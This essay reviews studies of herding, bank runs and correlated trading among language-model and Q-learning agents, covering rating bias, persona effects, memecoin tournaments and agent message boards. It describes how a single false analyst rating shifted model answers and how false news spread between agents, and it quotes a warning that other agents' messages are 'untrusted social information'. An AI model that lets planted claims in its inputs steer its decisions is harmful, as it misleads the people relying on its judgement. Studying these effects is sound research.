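*Fin-Bias* (Hu and Zhao, 2026) tests how much an analyst's opinion influences a language model's own rating of a company. It uses 8,868 analyst reports on individual companies, each of which opens with a rating of bullish, neutral or bearish. Nineteen models gave their own rating after reading the report as published, without its opening sentence, or with a false rating in that sentence.

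The "herding score" is the percentage of reports on which the model agreed with the stated rating. GPT-5 scored 94.6 when it saw the analyst's rating and 87.4 when it didn't. Most of this agreement isn't herding, because the rest of the report presumably supports the analyst's view and 72 percent of the ratings are bullish. The effect of seeing the rating is the difference between the two scores, which is 7 points for GPT-5 and ranges from 6 to 21 points across the models.

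The false ratings are a better test because they conflict with the rest of the report. Models' answers matched them 38 percent of the time on average, from 11 percent for Gemma 7B to 60 percent for Mistral 7B. GPT-5's answers matched them 34 percent of the time. Without a stated rating, its answer had differed from the analyst's on about 13 percent of reports, so a false rating chosen at random would have matched its answer on only about 6 percent. One false sentence in a report of roughly 4,000 tokens (units of text a little shorter than a word) therefore changed GPT-5's answer in about a quarter of cases.

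It is less clear that this did any harm, because the models' independent judgement had very little value on this task. Hu and Zhao compared the ratings with later stock returns and found that the analysts were right 33 percent of the time. Always answering "neutral" would have been right 40 percent of the time, because that share of the stocks counted as neutral. GPT-5 was right 33.0 percent of the time with the analyst's rating and 33.6 percent without it. Removing every strongly opinionated sentence from the reports raised this to 34.2 percent.

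The experiment also involved one opinion and one agent at a time, so it shows deference to an expert more than to a crowd.

### Joining the majority's trading style

*Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) gave agents an actual majority to follow. In each simulation, 32 agents traded five American stocks at their real 2024 prices. Half began as fundamental traders, who study company accounts, and half as technical traders, who study price patterns. Every ten trading days, the agents learned how well each style had done and how many agents used it, then decided whether to switch.

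Sixteen of the agents had a persona that encouraged herding, and the other 16 had a neutral one. Whenever an agent switched, the researchers recorded what share of the population was already using its new style. If the herding persona worked, this share should have been higher for the agents that had it.

The difference was statistically significant for Qwen2.5 72B (p = 0.04) but not for GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek or Gemini. Even the Qwen result is weak evidence, because if the persona had no effect on any of the four models, there would still be about a 19 percent chance of at least one result below the 0.05 threshold.

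The score also largely misses agents that conform by joining the majority early and staying there, because it counts only switches. Simple rule-based traders did show significant herding on the same test, so it can detect strong herding. But the test compares agents told to herd with agents not told to, so it mainly measures how well a persona works and doesn't show whether the models herd by themselves.

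Personas had much more effect in a simpler setting. Yee and Koh (2026), in *Large Language Models as Calibrated Measurement Instruments for Behavioral Parameters*, gave four models short, made-up financial scenarios. The models' usual herding rate was somewhat below the 65 to 75 percent that the researchers cite for people, but a persona that treated agreement among the crowd as information raised it to 90 percent. Li and colleagues' agents also had to consider prices, accounts and the past returns of both styles, which may have weakened the persona's effect.

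### Stocks that go viral

Human investors do buy stocks that are popular online. De Giorgi, Hirt and Schüttler (2026) found in *From Memes to Markets* that attention on the Reddit forum WallStreetBets increased the number of investors holding a stock on the trading app Robinhood, and that more attention had a larger effect.

Garcia (2026), in *Too Smart to be Human*, reports the opposite for language models: when a stock went viral, agents' buying fell by 45 percent. Garcia attributes this to training text that contains more advice on how people should invest than descriptions of how they do. This could also help explain why agents follow the crowd with songs, since warnings against popular songs are rarer than warnings about hyped stocks. CFA Institute's *Attention Bias in AI-Driven Investing* (2026) raises the contrary risk that models learn from financial information that is already heavily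 skewed.

An online appendix, *GLEES Implementation Details*, describes what appears to be the same experiment. Over 252 simulated days, 96 agents could trade Apple, Nvidia and two meme stocks, AMC and GameStop. The meme stocks went viral on day 60 for a third of the agents, on day 120 for another third, and never for the rest. When they went viral, mentions jumped from a few hundred to at least 45,000. Prices followed a random path that the agents' trades could not affect.

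Several features of this design make the 45 percent hard to interpret. Some agents were instructed to be sceptical. One of the six personas avoids viral stocks, and another, the dividend seeker, trades only blue-chip companies and has specific instructions to avoid AMC and GameStop. Transaction costs also rose when the stocks went viral. Agents whose persona feared missing out cited this cost, which Garcia puts at 0.15 percent, in 61 percent of their explanations for not buying. Prices in the appendix rise by an average of 0.03 percent a day, so an agent would need five days of average growth to recover the cost.

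The dividend seekers reduced their buying the most, by almost 10 percentage points. If they followed their instructions, they weren't buying the meme stocks anyway, so they must have bought less of Apple and Nvidia. The outcome in the appendix seems to be whether an agent bought any stock that day, so those purchases would count. Much of the fall may then be due to higher costs or a general retreat from trading, rather than lower demand for the viral stocks. Agents with the fear-of-missing-out persona hardly changed their buying, so even they didn't follow the crowd as people do. Repeating the experiment with constant costs, and counting only purchases of AMC and GameStop, would show whether popularity itself makes the agents less likely to buy.

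## Runs on a fund: agents that must guess whether others will withdraw

In a run on a bank or an investment fund, each withdrawal reduces what the remaining investors will get. Investors can therefore copy each other purely out of fear that others will withdraw, even when they all know exactly how sound the fund is. In an information cascade, by contrast, agents use others' choices to infer something hidden, as when an agent takes a song's popularity as evidence that it is good.

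*Ex Machina*, a 2026 European Central Bank working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, tests two kinds of AI investor in a game with this structure. Programs that learned by trial and error usually acted together, but they withdrew from sound funds when there was a chance of default. Language models interpreted the payoffs correctly but differed in their predictions of what the other investors would do.

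### Why one investor's exit hurts the rest

Fifty investors each own one share of a mutual fund. Thirty of them are active, and they choose at the same time whether to redeem their share (sell it back to the fund) for 1 or stay invested until later. The other 20 always stay. To pay 1 to an investor who leaves, the fund has to give up assets worth 1.25, because it sells them at a discount. If W investors redeem, each investor who stays receives

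2θ × (50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W)

where θ is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how well the fund's investments are doing. The table below applies this formula, with the paper's own settings, to a fund with θ = 0.6.

| Others who redeem | Payoff from staying | Payoff from redeeming | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20 | 1 | Stay |
| 10 | 1.13 | 1 | Stay |
| 20 | 1.00 | 1 | Either |
| 29 | 0.79 | 1 | Redeem |

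This game has two stable outcomes, one in which everyone stays and one in which all 30 active investors leave. If everyone else stays, an investor who leaves gives up 0.20. If all the other active investors leave, an investor who stays loses 0.21. The 50 investors receive 60 in total if everyone stays, but only 45 in a run, when the active investors get 30 in total and the 20 passive investors get 0.75 each. The run costs the investors a quarter of what they would have received, although nothing was wrong with the fund's investments.

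Below θ = 0.5, redeeming is better whatever the others do. Above about 0.76, staying is always better, because it pays more than 1 even if 29 others redeem. Investors have to guess what the others will do only when θ is between these two values. In that range, theory predicts that either everyone will redeem or everyone will stay, but not which. Economists call this a coordination problem, and Diamond and Dybvig's 1983 model of bank runs has the same structure.

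Better information can break a cascade, but it would not necessarily prevent such a run, because these investors already know that θ is 0.6.

### Learning from payoffs and reasoning from a description

The programs that learn by trial and error use Q-learning, a method that Anand and colleagues credit to Watkins (1989). A Q-learning program starts with no information about the rules. For each level of θ, it stores one estimate of what redeeming pays and another of what staying pays. It usually takes the action with the higher estimate, but sometimes it chooses at random in case the other action is better. It then updates the estimate for the action it took:

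new estimate = 0.9 × old estimate + 0.1 × payoff

Thirty of these programs played 500,000 rounds together, and the researchers repeated the training 25 times. At first the programs chose at random. By the end, they chose randomly less than 1 percent of the time, on the assumption that experimenting is costly.

The language model investors were 30 separate calls to DeepSeek's R1-0528, a reasoning model. Each agent received the payoff formula, the numbers and an instruction to maximise its return, then made a single decision. The researchers tested 25 values of θ from 0.4 to 1, with three rounds of decisions. They set the temperature to zero to make the answers as consistent as possible.

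Anand and colleagues attribute the differences in behaviour to the agents' architecture, meaning how they turn information into decisions. But the Q-learners had also spent hundreds of thousands of rounds adapting to each other, while the language models had never seen another investor's choice. Having the language models play repeatedly too would show how much of the difference comes from practice.

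### Identical agents with different expectations

When the fund could not default, all investors of both kinds redeemed if θ was below 0.5 and stayed if θ was high enough that staying was always better. Between those values, the Q-learners all switched from redeeming to staying at about θ = 0.558, where staying pays 1 on average if each of the other 29 investors decides by tossing a coin. They may have settled there because the other investors' choices were close to random early in training.

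In the same range, some language models redeemed while others stayed, and fewer redeemed as θ rose. In a version with default risk, the agents' reasoning showed that they had correctly calculated how many others would have to leave before redeeming became the better choice (20 at θ = 0.6, for example), so bad arithmetic does not explain why their choices differed.

The agents disagreed about how many would leave. At θ = 0.55, some stayed because they expected the others to choose the outcome that was best for everyone. Others redeemed because they expected everyone to play safe, assumed that each investor was equally likely to stay or leave, or considered only the worst case. The researchers suggest that tiny numerical differences between calls were enough to produce different reasoning. Copies of one model with identical instructions can therefore act differently when the problem has more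 than one reasonable answer.

The evidence about these expectations is weaker than the evidence about the arithmetic. A second language model classified each agent's belief from its written reasoning, but its instructions also included the agent's final decision, and that decision could have influenced its classifications. Anand and colleagues also argue that the disagreement shows the agents were not just retrieving a known solution from their training data. But the literature on bank runs describes both outcomes, so agents could retrieve either one.

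### Why a chance of default makes Q-learners leave

In another version of the game, θ is the probability that the fund pays investors who stay; otherwise, they get nothing. The fund pays more when it survives, so staying is worth the same on average as before, and investors who care only about the average should not change their behaviour.

The language models hardly changed theirs, but the Q-learners kept redeeming until θ reached about 0.85, well into the range where staying is better whatever the others do. At that level, they received 1 by redeeming, when they could have averaged 1.70 if all had stayed.

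Anand and colleagues explain this with the "hot stove effect", a term from Denrell and March (2001) that refers to Mark Twain's remark that a cat burnt by a hot stove will never sit on a cold one either. The effect follows from how Q-learners update their estimates. Suppose θ is 0.8, everyone stays, and a program correctly estimates that staying is worth 1.60. Each default reduces its estimate by a tenth, so five defaults in a row take it to 1.44, 1.30, 1.17, 1.05 and then 0.94, at which point redeeming looks better.

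Five defaults in a row happen only once in 3,125 attempts, but each program encounters each value of θ about 20,000 times. Once a program starts redeeming, it receives a safe 1 and rarely tries staying again, so it has few chances to correct the mistake. Its exit also makes staying less rewarding for the others. If the other 29 investors have all left, staying at θ = 0.8 pays only 1.05 on average, so even a program that does try staying again has little reason to continue.

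*Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) calls this a "lose-lose" outcome. It differs from the collusion that other studies have found among price-setting Q-learners, because those programs coordinated on outcomes that increased their profits.

Further tests support the explanation. When investors received 0.75 instead of nothing after a default, with the average payoff unchanged, the Q-learners switched to staying at a θ about 0.20 lower. At θ = 0.8, the Q-learners first learned to stay, then drifted back towards redeeming, and did so sooner if they learned faster by giving more weight to recent payoffs. The researchers suspect that, with enough training, all the Q-learners would redeem unless default were impossible. The switch at 0.85 therefore depends partly on when the researchers stopped the training.

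Even a single Q-learner could make this mistake, so it is as much a flaw in learning as a run. Developers could reduce it by giving less weight to recent payoffs or by letting programs keep experimenting. Anand and colleagues acknowledge that constant experimentation would make the estimates more accurate but consider it unrealistic because training costs money. That seems too pessimistic for a firm that could train its programs in simulation, where a wrong choice costs almost nothing.

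In the Stanford Digital Economy Lab interview *Does artificial intelligence pose a threat to financial stability?* (2025), Kazinnik said that language models were safer for financial stability and Q-learners were more coordinated. Language models are clearly safer when default is possible. When default was not possible, all the Q-learners stayed in the fund at any θ above 0.558, while some language models still redeemed.

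### Private signals bring the language models together

The researchers also hid θ and gave each investor a private estimate of it, which was off by up to 0.01 or 0.05. Surprisingly, this less precise information made the language models agree more about how to play.

Economists call this kind of game a global game. Suppose every investor redeems if her signal is below some cut-off. An investor whose signal is at the cut-off can't tell whether her signal is high or low compared with the others, so every number of other redemptions from 0 to 29 is equally likely. The cut-off is the value of θ at which staying pays an average of 1 across those 30 possibilities. With the settings above, it is about 0.572.

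All 30 language models expected the others to use a cut-off, and their redemptions followed the theory closely at both levels of precision, though in one round at θ = 0.55 with the less precise signals, 16 agents redeemed while the theory predicts about 22. The Q-learners also followed the theory when signals were precise, but redeemed too often when signals were less precise.

Anand and colleagues suggest that private signals might remedy the language models' lack of coordination, but signals could also coordinate a run. Theory predicts that with precise signals, all 30 active investors will abandon a fund at θ = 0.55, although everyone would be better off staying. Without signals, some of the language models stayed. Signals help a fund at θ = 0.65, which is above the cut-off, but make a complete run on the weaker fund more likely.

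The agents may also have recognised the problem from economics papers, since some of them identified it as a global game. The researchers tested for this only in the version without signals. A story about a fund, with no equations, produced about as many redemptions as the original instructions. When the choice was presented abstractly as "Action A" or "Action B", the agents redeemed less and were more optimistic about the others.

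Anand and colleagues suspect that mentioning money made the agents more risk-averse. But risk-averse agents should also have redeemed more when default was possible, and these agents did not. Anand and colleagues also concluded, in slides from December 2025, that risk aversion played no role in the agents' decisions. Perhaps the words "mutual fund" and "redeem" reminded the agents of past runs, making them more pessimistic about other investors without changing their attitude to risk.

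### How the agents compare with people

Anand and colleagues say that human investors, unlike language models, share expectations and conventions that help them coordinate. Their experiment can't confirm this because no people played the game.

*Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (Rajan and Ruaño, 2026) compares a model with people more directly. It gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini the choices from a laboratory experiment in which people picked either a fragile bank with a high return or a safer bank with a lower one, then decided whether to withdraw early. As the fragile bank became more vulnerable, the model chose the safer bank more often, and its early withdrawals rose mainly when vulnerability was highest. This broadly matched people's first-round choices, but the model's choices varied less. Adding examples to the model's instructions made the match worse.

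That result gives little support to the idea that people coordinate better because they think more alike. However, it covers one model and one experiment, and people's choices might have differed more from the model's after they had seen what others did.

Rajan and Ruaño then had the model play depositors in a simulation of the American bank failures of March 2023. Uninsured depositors withdrew 81 percent of the time, and insured depositors 35 percent. These figures probably include requests that the banks never processed, since no bank lost more than 40 percent of its deposits. The simulated banks failed in the same order as the real ones, but this is weak evidence about language models, because the researchers scripted part of the crisis and simple rule-based depositors produced the same order.

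### Bank runs over several rounds

A depositor at a real bank can wait, see how many others leave and decide again. Fu, Xu and Ren (2026), in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, simulated this with seven recent models, using 15 copies of one model at a time as depositors. In each of 12 rounds, depositors could withdraw their savings and get 1 per unit. Those who stayed to the end would get 1.114 per unit if the bank survived. The bank had little cash and had to sell assets at a loss once the cash ran out.

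The bank failed in 27 of 35 runs (77 percent). Its starting balance sheet implies that it could survive withdrawals of up to about 57 percent of deposits. Depositors who still had money in the bank at that point would recover about 0.84 per unit, so staying made sense only for a depositor who thought the bank had nearly a 60 percent chance of surviving.

This is consistent with the calmer results for DeepSeek R1. A payoff of 1.114 from staying corresponds to θ = 0.557 in the mutual fund game, within the range where the R1 agents disagreed. In a game with several rounds, even a divided group can start a run, because the first withdrawals weaken the bank and everyone sees them before deciding again.

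Some features of the experiment also encouraged withdrawals. The instructions told agents that they were "simulating the behavior of a single depositor", but did not tell them to maximise their earnings. They also reminded agents every round that "heavy redemptions in previous rounds may indicate elevated risk", which gives agents a reason to treat withdrawals as information about the bank, as in a cascade.

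The way agents made decisions probably mattered too. Each agent gave a probability of withdrawing, and the software used it to draw the decision at random. If every depositor gave a probability of just 7 percent in every round, about 58 percent would have left by the end, enough to make the bank fail. The average probability eventually rose to around 53 percent, so the agents did panic, but withdrawals drawn from low early probabilities could have started the panic. A version in which agents choose directly, which Fu and colleagues mention as a further check, would be valuable.

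They also tested three kinds of binding commitment to keep money in the bank. The bank could pay depositors to commit, it could ask them to commit without payment, or depositors could form their own coalition. The table shows how many of five banks survived for each model.

| Model | No commitments | Paid | Unpaid, bank asks | Coalition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
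| MiniMax-M3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| All models | 8 of 35 | 19 of 35 | 25 of 35 | 26 of 35 |

Payment helped less than the two unpaid arrangements, partly because the promised money added to the bank's debts. Early commitments mattered most. Across the study's bank and lending games, groups that committed more than 45 percent of the money within three rounds succeeded 82 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent for groups that committed 10 percent or less. Some of this difference may come from differences between the models, since agents willing to commit early may also be less inclined to run. The commitments also gave agents more up-to-date information about each other, so the experiment can't separate the effect of locking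 up deposits from the effect of knowing that others had.

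## Agents trading real money and agents that talk to each other

The agents in a 2026 tournament called DX Terminal Pro traded with real money, unlike those in the experiments so far. Their trades also moved the prices. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, whose company ran the tournament for 21 days, describe it in *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (2026). The 3,505 agents traded 12 memecoins, which are cryptocurrencies that pay no dividends and often start as jokes. They made about 300,000 transactions, worth about $20 million in total.

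Every agent ran on the same model, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, but the agents had different instructions. Owners set five sliders, which controlled how often the agent traded, how much risk it took, how large its trades were, how long it held tokens and how widely it diversified. They could also write a strategy in their own words, but they could not choose individual trades. The software prompted each agent 12 to 15 times an hour to buy, sell or do nothing.

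Agents with the activity slider at its lowest setting traded 2.8 percent of the time, and those at the highest setting traded 16.8 percent of the time. Barton and colleagues also report that 92.9 percent of trades fell in five-minute windows in which agents both bought and sold the same token. They infer that one model can produce varied behaviour if its copies have different instructions and holdings. This is probably true, but the figure is weak evidence for it, because even a window with fifty sales and one purchase counts. At the average rate of trading, about 87 percent of trades would have fallen in such windows if agents had chosen between buying and selling by coin toss.

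Many agents sometimes bought or sold the same token within a short time. On the third day, 1,544 of the 3,454 active accounts bought a token called FEET within an hour. The largest wave of selling consisted of 438 sales of a token called POOPCOIN, with a median gap of 9.5 seconds between sales. Over the whole tournament, the researchers counted 3,878 sell cascades, each with at least ten accounts selling the same token within ten minutes.

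### How many cascades would chance produce?

Ten accounts were only 0.3 percent of the total, and some would have sold the same token at about the same time by coincidence.

If all 300,000 transactions were trades, and half were sales spread evenly over 12 tokens and 21 days, each token would average 4.1 sales every ten minutes. If agents sold independently at random times, about 1 percent of ten-minute windows would contain ten or more sales. The 12 tokens had 3,024 windows each, or 36,288 in total, so chance would produce about 360 cascades, far fewer than 3,878.

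But some tokens were surely more popular than others. If two tokens accounted for half of all sales, each would average 12.4 sales every ten minutes, and chance would produce about 4,800 cascades, more than the researchers counted. The tournament also occasionally eliminated the smallest token, which concentrated trading further. The raw count therefore doesn't show that agents sold together more often than they would by chance.

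The transaction records could provide a better baseline. Researchers could shuffle the times of each account's sales of each token within each day, then count the cascades again. Repeating this many times would show how many cascades to expect from coincidence alone.

### Imitation or a common reaction?

Even a count far above that baseline would not establish herding, because agents may react to the same price or news without following each other. In the company's tests before the launch, for example, agents placed 4,938 sell orders in three hours when a token called DOGPANTS crashed during its elimination. Holding it could have paid better, because the tournament's rules compensated holders of eliminated tokens. The agents' instructions had emphasised the crash over the compensation, and any one agent could have made the same mistake alone.

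Models can also share odd preferences. In a separate test, the company attached different names to the same market data and found that models favoured tokens named after animals, even when they cited the data to explain their choices. Claude, GPT, Grok and Qwen had similar biases, so using several models might not prevent this correlated trading.

Barton and colleagues suggest a feedback loop as one possible explanation for the rush into FEET. The agents could not communicate, but each purchase raised the trading volume and momentum that later agents saw. The researchers acknowledge that shared instructions, data and model habits probably amplified the cascades, and do not single out one cause.

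Replaying the agents' decisions could separate these explanations. The company kept the instructions and market data behind every decision, so researchers could give fresh copies of the agents the inputs from just before a cascade and ask them what to do. They would tell half of the copies that one large account had caused the price to fall, and the other half that dozens of accounts had sold. If both groups sold equally often, they would be reacting to the price. If the second group sold more, the number of sellers would be influencing them. A third group, given the same data without the fall in price, would show how many agents would have sold anyway.

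### Two hundred agents with and without message boards

*Test-Time Communication in Trading Agent Swarms* (Fayaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a live experiment that came close to such a test. For seven trading days in October 2026, 200 agents traded American stocks and funds at live prices, each with $100,000 of pretend money. The agents ran on four models: Opus 5.5 (Anthropic), GPT-6.1 Sol (OpenAI), Grok 4.6 (xAI) and DeepSeek V4 Pro (DeepSeek). Their goal was to beat SPY, a fund that tracks 500 large American companies.

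Each model had five groups of ten agents. One group was isolated. Three had message boards: a competitive board that ranked members by their returns, a collaborative board with a team score, and a collaborative board on which agents could also wake a named colleague. In the fifth group, agents could read each other's notes but not send messages. Every agent outside the isolated group saw a warning that messages from other agents were "untrusted social information".

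The agents published 1,568 posts. Opus agents on the collaborative boards often addressed each other by name and described their own holdings, while Grok agents hardly ever did either. On the competitive board, none of the Opus agents' first 40 posts revealed a holding. One agent reasoned that sharing its ideas "could erode my edge if others copy it".

False information spread too. One DeepSeek agent mistook a news item about a March attack in Kuwait for a report of a new attack, and cited it in its notes as a reason to keep its energy investments. Another agent repeated the claim within two and a half minutes. A colleague checked the story and published a correction about seven minutes after the original note. The first agent received the correction the next day, but at the end of the experiment its notes still described a new attack.

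### Copied phrases, shared stocks and simultaneous sales

The researchers used the order in which agents started work each morning to separate imitation from similar reactions to the same information. This order changed daily and was unrelated to an agent's past returns. Two agents that started within a minute of each other could not see each other's morning posts, but an agent that started much later could almost always see the earlier agent's posts.

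Agents that could not see each other's posts still shared a new eight-word phrase 14 percent of the time, because they had received the same research or used the same templates. Seeing the other agent's post raised the rate by 6.8 percentage points (95 percent interval 1.7 to 11.8), so agents did copy some wording.

The same method showed no clear effect on that morning's trades. The researchers compared the effect of a longer gap between starting times in communicating groups and in isolated groups, where only timing could matter. The difference was 2.4 percentage points, with an interval from −4.1 to 9.3. This doesn't rule out a meaningful effect, since pairs of communicating agents made a matching trade on only 21 percent of mornings. The comparison also covers only fresh posts, and some ideas took days to spread. On one Opus board, an agent proposed a rule for selling semiconductor stocks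 on 2 October, and all ten members had adopted it before the market opened on 5 October. Only one agent in the other Opus groups used the rule.

Communication also seems to have made some groups' holdings more alike. The researchers measured overlap as the share of two accounts invested in the same assets, excluding SPY. If one account has 10 percent in Nvidia and another has 15 percent, Nvidia adds 10 percentage points to their overlap. The table gives each group's average overlap, followed by its return.

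| Group | DeepSeek | Grok | Opus | Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated | 14%, +0.16% | 8%, +0.35% | 18%, +0.82% | 2%, +1.62% |
| Competitive board | 30%, +0.55% | 20%, −0.56% | 31%, +0.09% | 0%, +0.74% |
| Collaborative board | 31%, −0.09% | 36%, −0.02% | 15%, +1.66% | 18%, +1.63% |
| Board with wake-up requests | 34%, +2.02% | 44%, −1.72% | 16%, +1.78% | 1%, +0.91% |
| Shared notes | 40%, −1.30% | 11%, +2.33% | 15%, +0.71% | 1%, +0.75% |

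Overlap was much higher in all the communicating DeepSeek groups and on all the Grok boards than in the isolated groups. The Opus groups showed no such pattern, and Sol's agents kept most of their money in SPY.

Agents can make the same trade without communicating, so a study of herding needs isolated agents as a baseline. All 50 Opus agents bought shares in the chipmaker TSMC, including the ten that could not communicate. Five of those ten bought at the same price in the same second. An agent's account of where it got an idea can also be misleading. All ten members of one Opus board adopted the same warning level for the bond market, and three credited the board. But nine of the ten agents on another Opus board also chose that level, although nobody had posted it there.

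Communicating and isolated groups differed most clearly in selling. In isolated groups, 14 to 53 percent of sales came within 30 minutes of another member's sale of the same stock, compared with 40 to 91 percent in communicating groups. For all four models, the isolated group had the lowest figure of the five. If communication made no difference, that would happen by chance once in 625 times. Part of the gap arises because agents that own the same stocks have more opportunities to sell them together. But when agents traded the same stock in the same direction on the same day, their timing was closer in 14 of the 16 communicating groups than in the isolated groups.

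### Did communication improve returns?

Together, the 200 accounts gained 0.62 percent while SPY gained 1.86 percent, and only 35 accounts beat SPY. Communication had no consistent effect on returns. The isolated groups averaged 0.74 percent and the communicating groups 0.59 percent, a difference much smaller than the gaps between models with the same kind of channel. Grok's best result came with shared notes, but so did DeepSeek's worst.

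A group's return depended largely on the holdings its members shared. All ten agents on Grok's worst board bought semiconductor stocks, and the group lost $19,748 on them. But DeepSeek's best group gained 2.02 percent with an overlap of 34 percent. Shared holdings make a group's result depend on fewer bets, and seven days is too short to tell whether those bets were good on average.

Each combination of model and channel had only one group, so a single early idea could also have shaped a group's whole week. Running several groups of each kind would show which differences recur. The result for isolated agents has some outside support. In *Market-Dependent Communication in Multi-Agent Alpha Generation*, Shi and Hollifield (2025) ran 450 simulations with five GPT-4o mini agents and found that isolated agents became as similar as those that talked.

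### People who chat while they trade

Human experiments have mostly measured the effect of chat on prices, not holdings. *The Role of Communication in Asset Market Experiments* (Luengo, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) ran 72 markets with eight traders each. In half of them, all traders could message the whole group throughout the session.

Chat had little effect on mispricing when the asset was simple. For the most complex asset, which combined dividends and interest as the Caltech share does, the average gap between price and value (RAD) was 100 percent of value without chat and 59 percent with it, a difference that was only marginally significant. The markets with chat also had three minutes of trading per period instead of two, so extra time to think could explain part of the difference.

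Among complex-asset markets with chat, those with more mispricing had more talk about strategy, including messages such as "go go go". Across all three assets, people in markets with high mispricing also called the asset undervalued more often, even when it was already too expensive. Such messages could feed a bubble, but rising prices may also just make people talk this way.

Earlier studies reviewed by Luengo and colleagues suggest that chat helps most when somebody has useful information to share. Oechssler and colleagues (2011) and Corgnet and colleagues (2024) found benefits when people communicated before trading and some of them had inside or private information. Heap and Zizzo (2011) found no benefit from an open chat room when nobody had such information. Steiger and Pelster (2020) found larger bubbles when traders talked face to face than when they could only send a "like".

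The message boards could not produce or prevent a bubble, because the agents' pretend trades had no effect on prices. Adding a message board to the Caltech market, where agents' orders set the price, would allow a much closer comparison with people.

### Changing what agents see

Fayaz and colleagues suggest showing agents what the others already hold, so they can avoid crowded investments. In Grok's shared-notes group, at least five agents wrote that their colleagues' stocks were crowded or that they would not copy them, and overlap stayed low. But one agent wrote that it would differ from two colleagues, then bought three stocks from their notes.

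The researchers instructed agents not to trust other agents, but they cite evidence that instructions do less to control herding than changes in how information is presented. In *Herd Behavior*, Cho, Guntuku and Ungar (2025) had five copies of GPT-4o mini answer difficult multiple-choice questions, see each other's answers, and then answer again. The agents changed their answers 55 percent of the time, and the rate was still 55 percent when they were told to be stubborn or agreeable.

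Changing how the other agents were presented had a much larger effect. The rate fell to 36 percent when they supposedly had only high school diplomas, they gave no reasons for their answers, and those who agreed were listed first. It rose to 63 percent when they supposedly had graduate degrees, they gave reasons, and those who disagreed were listed first.

Although the agents changed their answers less often under the conditions meant to weaken herding, all five ended up with the same answer 69 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent normally. Perhaps agents in the majority kept their answers while those in the minority still joined them. A trading firm that used this remedy to avoid concentrated bets could therefore end up with more of them. It would need to measure the overlap in its agents' holdings as well as how often they change their minds.

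### Alpha Arena

The best-known public contest, Alpha Arena, had language models trade in real markets. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes the first season, which ended in November 2025. One copy of each of six models received $10,000 and traded contracts on six cryptocurrencies, using the same instructions and numerical data. Final balances ranged from $12,231 for Qwen3-Max to $4,126 for GPT-5, according to ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*.

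The models traded differently. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely bet on falling prices, while Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so much more often. Qwen often took positions several times as large as those of GPT-5 and Gemini. A later round with eight models showed similar differences. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reports that in one two-week stock contest, Grok 4.20 made 158 trades while Qwen made 1,418 with the same instructions. Only six of the round's 32 results were profitable.

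These differences suggest that trading would be less correlated in a mixed market than in a single-model one, but the contest had only one account per model, so it can't show how much less. Nof1 also found that the correlations between models varied from run to run. A better test would give each model several accounts and compare how similarly accounts trade when they share a model and when they don't.

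Different models can still make the same mistake. In early tests, Nof1 listed prices from newest to oldest and labelled them clearly, but several models read them in the opposite order. Those models would have mistaken a falling price for a rising one. Such an error could make agents from different companies buy at the same time without copying each other.

Alpha Arena can't show whether agents create bubbles, because its agents traded too little to move prices. In one trade that Nof1 describes, Claude bought contracts on 0.62 bitcoin when the exchange had contracts on about 25,459 bitcoin outstanding, roughly 41,000 times as many. An agent trading such small amounts can join a bubble, but its purchases won't noticeably raise the next price that it and the other models receive. The memecoin agents did move prices, but their tokens had no known fundamental value against which to measure a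 bubble.

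## Shared models and financial stability: from experiments to economies of agents

The five isolated agents that bought TSMC shares in the same second traded far too little to move the price. Millions of such accounts might move it, because correlated trades do not cancel out, however many traders there are.

### Why adding agents does not help

Suppose each of N agents makes one trade, counted as positive for a purchase and negative for a sale, with a standard deviation of σ. If every pair of trades has a correlation of ρ, the variance of their sum consists of N variances of σ² and N(N − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average trade:

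σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

Adding agents shrinks (1 − ρ)/N towards zero but does not change ρ. With 1,000 agents and ρ = 0.3, the variance is 0.3007σ², so the standard deviation is 0.55σ. If the agents were independent, the standard deviation would be 0.03σ.

| Correlation between agents | 10 agents | 1,000 agents | 1,000,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.32σ | 0.03σ | 0.001σ |
| 0.01 | 0.33σ | 0.10σ | 0.10σ |
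| 0.1 | 0.44σ | 0.32σ | 0.32σ |
| 0.3 | 0.61σ | 0.55σ | 0.55σ |

Dividing N by 1 + (N − 1)ρ gives the number of independent traders whose average would vary as much. For 1,000 agents with a correlation of 0.3, that number is 3.3. Even a correlation of 0.01, too small to notice when comparing two accounts, more than triples the standard deviation of the average for 1,000 agents.

Buying models from several companies may lower the correlation less than hoped. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) measured how similarly pairs of leading models behaved in a simulated market. Pairs of more capable models behaved more alike, and sharing a provider made no significant difference. The reported statistics imply that only seven or eight models were tested, and each model appears in several pairs, so the evidence is weaker than the p-values suggest. But if the pattern holds, models from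 rival companies will trade more alike as they improve.

### A simulation of automated wealth management

In *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, Kohli (2026) asks what such correlation would do to the stock market if AI agents managed many people's savings. The study uses a simulation in which the agents follow fixed rules and are not language models. Some settings come from real data, including 33 years of returns on 20 large American companies and the market shares of AI providers. Others are assumptions, such as the share of the stock market that agents manage (5 percent in the main version).

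Every client has an agent that forms a view of each stock, adjusts the client's portfolio slightly, checks the portfolio's risk and trades at once. The agents tend to extrapolate recent returns. Of the remaining variance in an agent's views, 40 percent is particular to the client, 31 percent is common to clients of the same provider, and 29 percent is common to all providers. Setting extrapolation aside, the views of two clients' agents therefore have a correlation of 0.60 if the clients share a provider and 0.29 if they don't.

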